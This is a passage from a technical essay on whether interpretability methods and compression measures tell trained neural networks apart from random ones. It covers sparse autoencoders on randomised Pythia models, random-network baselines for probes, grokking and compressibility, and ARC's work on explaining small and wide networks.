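Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text, and 100 of its features were scored. Features from the three random versions scored about as well as those from the trained model, while features from the control scored close to chance. This held for all five model sizes and for SAEs with different numbers of features. Repeating some of the experiments with a billion tokens gave similar results.

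For the largest model, Heap and colleagues give details of 16 example features per version, two from each of eight layers. The table shows the average of these features' scores and their average entropy. Entropy measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, and is 0 if the feature responds to only one token.

| Version | Score | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
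|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Sixteen features are too few to rank the first four versions by score, but the difference in entropy is large and matches the full results. Features in the trained model respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random models still respond to only one or a few. A typical feature from layer 28 of a random model responds only to the ampersand, and its description scores a perfect 1. A feature from layer 16 of the trained model responds to numbers in postal addresses, such as the 8 in "Largo Augusto 8", so it depends on the surrounding words as well as the token.

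Other measures of SAE quality also did not clearly separate trained from random models. The SAEs reproduced the activations of the random models much better than those of the control. On some measures, the models with freshly randomised weights were closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because the randomised weights matched the size of the trained weights, which can differ greatly from the size at initialisation.

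One common measure tests how well a model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. This makes sense only for the trained model, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and said that features from random and trained models were similarly interpretable. The revised title is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. This newer claim, about the metrics, fits the evidence better. An appendix to the revision plots each feature's score against its entropy, which reveals a difference that doesn't show up in the average score. Only the trained model has features that respond to many different tokens and still score highly.

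### Structure that comes from the text

One explanation for the high scores is that the features come from the input. Text is sparse in the relevant sense, since each position holds just one of about 50,000 possible tokens. Heap and colleagues show why a random layer needn't destroy such structure. Suppose that a list of activations x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz plus some noise, where D is a grid of numbers. Multiplying by a grid of weights W gives

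Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The same few features are still active, and only the directions that represent them have changed. An SAE can learn the new directions as easily as the old ones.

The embeddings don't need to be meaningful either. If every token has a random list of 4,096 numbers, the correlation between two tokens' lists is typically about 1/64, so they are easy to tell apart. A transformer's residual connections also help carry the token's identity from layer to layer. With 262,144 features, an SAE has room for about five for each token in the vocabulary.

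The control supports this explanation. It keeps all the trained weights, but its inputs no longer identify the tokens, and the scores fall to chance. When the weights are completely random but each token has a fixed embedding, the scores rise again. The scores therefore depend heavily on whether token information reaches the layer, and much less on what the layer has learned to do with it.

Finding a feature for the ampersand in a random transformer is therefore not surprising in ARC's sense. Almost any draw of the weights would give the ampersand its own direction, so we learn very little about the particular network by finding it.

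### Structure that comes from the architecture

A random network might also make its activations sparser than its inputs. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features, with about five active at a time, and represented each data point with 256 numbers. They passed the data through a small random ReLU network and trained SAEs on its outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance but no hidden features.

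Before the data passed through the random network, the artificial data was much easier for the SAEs to describe sparsely than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, because the network's outputs were fairly sparse whichever input it received. Passing real word embeddings through a random network also made them easier to describe sparsely. So the architecture can produce some of the sparsity an SAE is trained to find, just as it can bias a network towards simple functions.

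These tests used small networks without attention layers. Sparse activations are also not necessarily meaningful. In the control, for example, activations pass through the usual layers but don't give features that anyone can describe. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the input's sparsity matters more in random transformers than adding to it.

Researchers had found a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Some kinds of map changed as they should, but others, such as those made by guided backpropagation, barely changed even though the classifier had lost what it had learned. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector,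 which finds outlines in a photograph without any trained network. A person could mistake a clear outline of a bird for evidence that the classifier had recognised the bird by its shape.

A companion paper from the same year, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, conjectured that the early layers dominate saliency maps and that the architecture strongly shapes what those layers represent, even before training. Randomising the weights has since become a common check on new saliency methods. A method that fails can't be showing what the network learned, but a method can pass and still highlight the wrong pixels, because the check only tests whether the map changes with the weights.

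### Structure that the scoring rewards

Several researchers who work on SAEs accepted the results of Heap and colleagues but attributed them to the scoring method. A feature that responds to a single token is the easiest kind to describe, since "the word *vegetables*" is enough to predict when it will be active. An SAE trained on a random transformer has many such features, so it scores well even if it has none of the more abstract ones that researchers hope to find.

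They also pointed out that the basic test was not new. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) had trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They looked at the features themselves, whereas automated scoring reduces each feature to a number. Many features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, but the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that their trained model had learned richer structure than the text alone could supply.

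The evidence from Heap and colleagues largely supports this criticism. In the random models, features tied to fewer tokens tended to have higher scores. The researchers also trained deliberately poor SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many features as activations and only four features active at a time. These SAEs reproduced the activations much less accurately, but their features scored about the same.

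Some of the printed examples suggest that the scores are unreliable even for individual features. One feature in a random model has the description "polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.95, but its printed examples all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple". The description may come from other passages, or the language model may have picked out the correct markings because they kept falling on the same few letters. In the trained model, a person could easily name another feature, since its five printed examples all mention Procter & Gamble, but its description is "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words" and it scores only 0.71.

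The text and the scoring together can account for most of the result. Token identities survive the random layers, the SAE learns features that correspond to them, and those features score well on the test. The architecture may also help the SAE, but the evidence for that comes mainly from much smaller networks. If the scoring explains the result, the same scores are also weaker evidence that SAEs work on trained models. Heap and colleagues recommend using random models as a routine comparison and developing better measures of how abstract a feature is.

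### Training only the embeddings

The results in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) seem harder to dismiss. Zhong and Andreas left the internal layers of a transformer at their random initial values and trained only the input embeddings and the corresponding output weights. The resulting models could do modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2), balance parentheses, recall associations and generate some simple text.

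"Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers" concluded that some algorithmic abilities are present in a transformer before training and that suitable inputs can bring them out. In one sense this must be right, since the internal weights never changed. But training chose the embeddings to suit those weights. Suppose the task is to add two numbers from 0 to 99 and keep the last two digits of the sum. The table of answers has 10,000 entries with 100 possibilities each, so specifying it takes about 66,000 bits. With 1,024 numbers in each embedding, training can adjust about 205,000 numbers at the input and output, which is more than enough freedom to account for the correct answers.

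Zhong and Andreas also found visible structure in the embeddings trained for modular addition, some of which arranged the numbers in circles. This suits the task because moving round a circle brings you back to the start, as counting past 99 does. The random layers have to combine the two numbers nonlinearly, and a wide random network does this in many ways at once. Training finds embeddings and output weights that use the helpful combinations and cancel the rest.

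An explanation of how such a model adds would need to include the random weights, since embeddings fitted to one set of internal layers would not generally work with another. But the model adds, rather than computing something else, because training selected the embeddings. Calling addition an ability of the random layers leaves out that selection.

Nobody had adjusted the trained embeddings kept in some of the random Pythia models to suit the random layers, so those models give no evidence about what random layers can compute with suitable inputs. Their SAE features scored no better than those of models with random embeddings.

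### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with the usual methods. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

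The paper treats random networks as interpretability's dead salmon. Its main examples use probes, simple classifiers that try to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. In the past, researchers often compared a probe with random guessing. The paper instead proposes comparing it with probes trained on many random versions of the same network. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

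p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

A trained network that beats every one of 20 random networks gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, and one that beats every one of 100 gets about 0.0099. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5 per cent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT, an older language model, with 100 random networks. On film reviews, probes at every layer of the trained model predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. This makes sense because the probe receives the average of the activations over the whole text, and even in a random network this average partly records which words were present. The probe's own training can then link "awful" with negative reviews.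 The result doesn't rule out that BERT has learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers.

For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognising the word. The other layers still contain the information, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that they computed it. The paper recommends reporting the trained model's margin over the random networks instead of over guessing.

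The right comparison depends on the question. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while randomising one block of layers tests whether that block mattered. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe would fit any labels it was given, and a partly trained model can show when a pattern appeared. Some of these tests take little compute even for large models, because they don't require retraining.

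Beating a random network is only weak evidence for an explanation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations may do it. Its example is a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off B alone doesn't change the output, so A appears to explain it, but switching off A alone doesn't change it either. Comparing the network with random ones would not reveal that both units matter. To discover that, one has to force each unit to 1 while the input is 0 and see that the output changes.

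Methods that intervene on a network's activations can also find explanations in random networks. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, match its steps to parts of the network, and test the match by swapping activations between inputs. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. If the matching is flexible enough, it can itself perform much of the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

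The paper's last experiment separates the contributions of the data and the layers. It trains probes on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. A probe on the trained embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, a probe explained about 38 per cent. Someone who probed only the last layer of that random model could correctly report that its activations contain a rough map of the world, but the map came from the embeddings, and the random layers only degraded it.

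## Does training make a network easier to compress and to explain?

Training changes both a network's storage length, which is the number of bits needed to rebuild it, and its structure length, which is the number of bits needed to state its patterns. The structure length is the first part of the two-part descriptions discussed earlier. The random 256-wide network has a storage length of about 3.5 million bits but a structure length of at most the few hundred bits that specify the initialisation rule.

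Training may turn noise into pattern, in which case storage length would fall while structure length rose from almost nothing. Structure length might later fall again if the network first memorises its training examples and then finds a general rule, because a rule can be much shorter than a list of examples. Experiments on small networks support this rise and fall in structure length. Whether storage length falls depends on how much of the original noise we choose to keep.

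### A learned direction in a grid of noise

Take an n-by-n grid G of independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/n, and suppose that training adds one learned direction of strength s:

W = G + s uvᵀ.

Here u and v are vectors of n numbers, each scaled to length 1, and uvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. The learned part measures how far an input extends along v, multiplies that by s, and outputs u times the result.

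We can split any grid of weights into n parts of this form, with directions perpendicular to one another. The strengths of these parts are the grid's singular values. In a large grid of pure noise, these values spread between 0 and 2.

The learned part and the noise reinforce each other slightly. If the input is v, the learned part produces an output of length s along u. The noise adds an output of length about 1, nearly perpendicular to u, so the total length is √(s² + 1), or 3.16 when s = 3. Tilting the input a little to use the noise gives a longer output, and by random matrix theory, the maximum is s + 1/s, or 3.33. This formula holds only when s is greater than 1. Below that, the largest singular value stays at 2, and its direction is unrelated to the learned one. The table gives the values for very large grids, along with the correlation between u and the strongest output direction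 in W, which is √(1 − 1/s²) when s is above 1.

| Learned strength s | Largest singular value | Correlation with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

The learned part is not noticeable in individual weights. At width 256 with s = 3, it contributes about 0.012 to a typical weight, compared with about 0.063 from the noise.

It also helps very little with compression. A code for Gaussian noise uses more bits for larger weights, and at width 256 each unit of the grid's total squared size takes about 185 bits. Taking out the strongest direction lowers that total by 3.33², or about 11.1, which saves about 2,050 bits. But we then have to record the 512 numbers in u and v, which takes 1,024 bits at two bits each, and the rounding loses about a fifth of the saving. The net gain is roughly 600 bits, while the whole grid, rounded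 to steps of 2⁻¹² as before, takes about 660,000. In pure noise, taking out the strongest direction would save only about 740 bits, less than it takes to record that direction.

Learning has therefore raised the structure length from zero to about 1,000 bits while cutting the storage length by less than 0.1 per cent. The saving becomes large only if we can discard the noise. At width n, the learned part takes 2n numbers and the noise takes n², so at width 256 we would store 512 numbers instead of 65,536.

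A learned part can reliably affect the output even when it is too weak to recover from this grid alone. Suppose s = 0.9 and a unit in the next layer reads its input along u. When the input to the grid is v, this unit receives 0.9 from the learned part and typically only about 0.06 from the noise.

### Memorising first and finding the rule later

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) tracked the compressed size of small transformers as they learned arithmetic modulo 113. The networks trained on 20 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for addition and multiplication, and on 30 per cent for subtraction and division. Networks on such tasks often show grokking, in which they soon get every training example right while failing on the rest, and many steps later suddenly get the rest right too.

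The researchers compressed the raw weights with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, and the compressed size hardly changed during training. They attribute this to random information left over from initialisation and training. Some of the networks had weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At the settings they used, weight decay alone would reduce a weight to 37 per cent of its initial value after 1,000 steps and to 0.005 per cent after 10,000. But computers usually store weights with a fixed number of significant digits, so noise takes up about as much space after it has shrunk.

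DeMoss and colleagues therefore allowed the compressed network to differ from the original, as long as its loss on the training data (a score for how badly it predicts) changed by less than a chosen amount. They used a search program to set how coarsely to round the weights and how many singular directions to keep. Keeping k directions of an m-by-n grid takes k(m + n) numbers. For a grid of 512 by 128, ten directions take 6,400 numbers instead of 65,536, and keeping more than 102 directions saves nothing. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

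As expected, the compressed size by this measure rose as networks with regularisation (a penalty or added noise that discourages complicated weights) memorised the training examples, and fell as they began to generalise. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed large. The pattern held when the researchers changed how much the loss could vary.

Some arithmetic suggests why the size should fall. For addition, 20 per cent of the table is about 2,554 sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes 6.8 bits to store, so listing them takes about 17,400 bits. The rule "add, then take the remainder after dividing by 113" takes at most a few hundred bits and also gives the other 80 per cent of the table.

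The measured fall is weaker evidence for this account than it might seem. One of the penalties pushed the singular values towards a few strong directions, the structure that the compression method exploits. With rounding alone, the size estimates were about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall in some networks trained with ordinary weight decay. Even the smallest networks were too big for a standard formula to guarantee that they would generalise. With 2,554 training examples, the formula gives no useful guarantee unless the compressed size is below about 5,000 bits. So a network may follow a short rule and still take many times as many bits to store as the rule itself.

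Other measures of complexity also fell as networks learned to generalise. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) uses the linear mapping number, roughly a count of the linear pieces in a network's function. In three-layer networks learning addition modulo 31, the composition of permutations, or a bitwise operation called XOR, this number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. For XOR, it also rose briefly after the network had generalised, then fell again. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) found that generalisation in modular arithmetic coincided with falling complexity, but it describes its account of transformers as a hypothesis, not a proof about how training works.

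If the answers were random numbers, there would be no rule to find. A network that fitted all 2,554 of them would need at least 17,400 bits of structure, and further training could not reduce this. DeMoss and colleagues argue that any network which memorises random labels must be complex, though they did not test this. The network's perfect score on the training examples could still be explained, but the explanation would be as long as the list of answers it memorised, like the lookup table that ARC accepts as an explanation of memorised facts.

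### Language models become harder to compress

Large language models don't show the same late fall. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at many stages of training. For each stage, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. An increase of 0.5 divides the model's probability for the correct next token by about 1.6 on average. Later stages needed finer rounding, so training made the models harder to compress.

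They explain this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters can give the same result. Suppose that we choose weights at random from a region around the trained ones. The theory says that the chance of getting a loss within ε of the trained network's loss shrinks roughly like

ε^λ

as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. In bits, the surprise of such a lucky draw grows like λ log₂(1/ε).

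For example, if a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², w₂ doesn't matter, and the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. When ε = 1/256, specifying good enough weights takes about 8 bits in the first model and 4 in the second, apart from a constant. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2, but a neural network's λ can be much smaller because many changes to its weights make no difference.

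Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose length depends on λ, and they argue more informally that the precision each weight needs should also grow with λ. In the Pythia models, the required precision did rise with the estimated λ. A straight line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation over much of training, though the fits leave out some stages. Nobody knows the true λ of models this large, and the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings.

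Their code gives shorter descriptions to functions that more settings of the weights can produce, which is close to the bias towards simple functions discussed earlier. It also connects the measurement to how surprising a behaviour is. A larger λ means that random weights would be less likely to do as well, so there is more to explain in the trained model's performance.

By this measure an untrained language model should be almost perfectly compressible. It gives roughly equal probability to each of about 50,000 tokens, so its loss is about ln 50,000, or 10.8. Setting every weight to zero would make the probabilities exactly equal and barely change the loss. But its weights are incompressible if we have to reproduce them exactly. The original guess about storage length is therefore wrong by both measures. The file that reproduces the weights exactly starts near its maximum size and hardly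 shrinks during training, while the smallest file that preserves the loss starts near zero and grows as the model learns.

Language models probably differ from the arithmetic networks because no single rule covers what they have to predict. A network that learns modular addition can discard its memorised sums once it has learned the rule. A language model also learns names, dates and spellings that don't follow from any rule it has learned, so it has to keep them memorised.

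### Very wide networks that barely change

Training can also succeed while leaving almost every weight close to its random starting value. Suppose a network has a million units in its last hidden layer, and we train only the output weights to fit 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If the hidden values for different inputs are nearly uncorrelated, correcting the output for one input hardly affects the outputs for the others. Each correction can also be spread over all million weights, so for outputs of ordinary size, each weight needs to change by only about 4 per cent of its typical starting value.

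Training would make the output weights only about 0.1 per cent more spread out, so a histogram of them would look the same before and after. But the chance that random weights fit 1,000 unrelated labels is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the trained network's performance has a surprisal of about 1,000 bits.

Someone who had the inputs and labels could use them to shorten the weight file by about 1,000 bits, since the trained weights belong to the tiny share of possible weights that fit the data. If the labels were random, writing them down would take the same 1,000 bits, so there would be no net saving. If a short rule produced the labels, stating the rule would take fewer bits, and the file would become slightly more compressible. Even then, the saving would be about one ten-thousandth of the 10 million bits that the output weights take at roughly 10 bits each. Training does give the weights structure,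 but we can detect it only by examining them together with the data.

### Small networks that people can nearly explain

A network that somebody has explained completely would be the best test of whether a shorter description means better understanding. *AlgZoo*, ARC's January 2026 collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, includes one that has been almost completely explained. It is a recurrent network with ten weights that takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, which is simply the smaller of the two. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

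We can build a perfect version by hand. After reading the first number, a, the network stores ReLU(a) in one hidden unit and ReLU(−a) in the other, so that ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. When the second number, b, arrives, the units combine it with the stored values to get ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). The output weights compare these two values, so the network picks the second position when a is larger and the first when b is larger. Every weight is 1 or −1, so ten bits specify this version once we know the architecture.

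The trained network's weights are less tidy. Its output is a linear function of the two numbers within each of several wedges of the plane. ARC checked each wedge separately. The explanation took 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for which of the two numbers counts more heavily in four of the wedges, and about 22 bits for the fact that they count almost equally in the other two wedges. Almost no surprise remains in the error rate after the calculation, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to select the weights about that strongly. Storing the ten weights at 16 bits each would take 160 bits.

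The number of wedges grows exponentially with depth, so checking every one quickly becomes impractical. For a much deeper network, the explanation would take more bits than the weights. For a network with 32 weights that handles three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the check and believes it more or less understands the result.

This approach has so far failed on a network with 432 weights and 16 hidden units, which finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Researchers can explain parts of the network. One unit stores roughly the largest positive number seen before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds it, so adding the two updates the running maximum. But 11 of the 16 hidden units mostly have dense connections with no such simple explanation. ARC says that estimating this network's accuracy from its weights as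 efficiently as sampling does would be a major breakthrough.

ARC also built a network by hand that does the same task with 99 per cent accuracy. It uses 22 hidden units to track, for each number in the list, the maximum of the others. With the same layout as the trained network, it would have 726 weights instead of 432. The hand-built network is easier to understand, but it is larger because it represents each quantity separately, whereas the trained network uses the same units for several quantities.

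*Compact Proofs* (Gross et al., 2024) found a closer link between brevity and understanding. Its shorter proofs of a transformer's accuracy tended to go with a better understanding of the network. But a proof has to assume the worst about noise. In the grid from the start of this section, suppose s = 1.5 and a unit reads along u when the input is v. The noise typically changes the unit's value by about 0.06, so the result is almost certainly positive. A proof that uses only the noise's largest singular value has to allow for a change of 2, so it can't guarantee the sign. The proof could instead calculate the noise's effect on every input, but that would make it very long, even when the pattern it proves is short to state.

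### Noise that training creates

Dense connections like those in the 432-weight network can arise from superposition, the packing of many features into fewer numbers described earlier. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note published by Anthropic, studies a network that squeezes 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them. Only 20 directions can be perpendicular to each other in 20 dimensions, so reading one feature also picks up a little of many others.

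Multiplying the two steps together gives 10,000 connections between features, but the task needs only the 100 that connect each feature to itself. The researchers call the rest interference weights. They are not negligible, since two random directions in 20 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.22, though training can produce better directions than random ones. The network stores its weights in only 2,000 numbers, while a full grid of connections between features would need 10,000. But someone who reads the connections one by one will have trouble seeing that the rule is just "copy each feature".

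This noise comes from packing many features into a small space and is not left over from initialisation. Training can therefore reduce storage and make the connections harder to read at the same time.

Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random seed and compared the two. The useful connections were positive in both, while the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other. With longer training the interference became more regular, but it still didn't match between the two networks. In principle one could also remove each connection in turn and see whether the loss rises, but a language model with ten million features would have 10¹⁴ connections to test.

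Discarding small connections instead wouldn't work, because useful and unwanted connections overlap in size in a more realistic toy model, which packs 128 features into 16 numbers. Comparing seeds can also mislead. In some settings two networks represent different parts of the task, so a connection found in only one may still be useful. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to hold them with low confidence.

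### ARC's plan for trained networks

The Alignment Research Center compares its goal of explaining trained networks to a proof by induction, in which random networks form part of the base case. One way to get from there to trained networks relies on ARC's intuition, mentioned earlier, that structure implies efficient compression. ARC calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can quickly rebuild it and then run it. The plan has two steps:

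- find an estimator that works without an explanation string on everything that is not efficiently compressible;
- for anything that is, supply the compressed version as the explanation string, have the estimator check that it is valid, and apply the same method to it.

The hope behind the first step is that a method which works on typical random weights will work on all incompressible ones.

The second step is hard because the compressed version may be a program rather than a plain network. If a pseudorandom generator produced the weights, for example, the estimator would receive the generator and its seed, but would still have to treat the weights as though they were random. This helps explain ARC's interest in random recurrent networks, which can act as programs.

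The Alignment Research Center has also suggested that the explanation string could describe a more structured distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. For the noisy grid, the string would contain s, u and v and describe the weights as Gaussian, centred on s uvᵀ. A method for random weights would need to account for this known centre but could treat the rest as before. It could therefore use the 512 numbers that matter even though the other 65,536, which are random, are still present.

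Finding such a string after training may be impossible, as it is for a learned direction with s below 1. ARC therefore wants a second program to build the explanation as the network trains. This would make the noisy grid easy, because subtracting the initial weights from the current ones leaves exactly s uvᵀ, however small s is. Real training adds many overlapping changes, including accidental ones, and ARC's researchers say it is unclear whether the second program would always have enough time to find the compressed version.

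### A trained second layer

In 2025, ARC reported partial success on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights stays random and training adjusts only the second. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, because training could make the cumulants that the method discards large.

ARC instead approximates the network's output, before any final activation function, by a polynomial in its inputs. The explanation string lists the polynomial's coefficients. With 100 inputs, there are 10,000 second-degree coefficients and a million third-degree ones, counting repeats. If the hidden layer has 100 million units, the second layer has 100 million trained weights, so a string long enough to list those weights has ample room for the coefficients. This is the clearest case in ARC's work of a structure length far below the storage length. ARC believes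 that a program could learn the coefficients alongside the network.

Using these tables is the harder part, because the mean, variance and higher cumulants of the output are infinite sums of products of them. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sums in the time allowed. For a layer that is merely large, ARC was still looking for a faster method when it reported the work. ARC thought the finished algorithm might be complicated enough to run slower than sampling in practice, though it also saw reasons it might run faster.

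### Learning something that has no shorter description

Wu and colleagues have also used their estimates to train a network. They adjust a student network to imitate a random teacher network of a different width. An algorithm estimates the average difference between the networks' outputs from their weights, then calculates how changing the student's weights would reduce it. Normally, one would measure the difference by running both networks on many sample inputs. The researchers call their method mechanistic distillation and offer it as a proof of concept for simple settings.

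The student also shows that learning need not produce a compact pattern. Its behaviour has a reason, since training selected its weights to copy the teacher. But the teacher's weights are independent random draws, so they have no description much shorter than the weights themselves. If a student copied a 256-wide teacher almost perfectly, stating what it had learned could take millions of bits. Someone who had the student but not the teacher might find no pattern in it.
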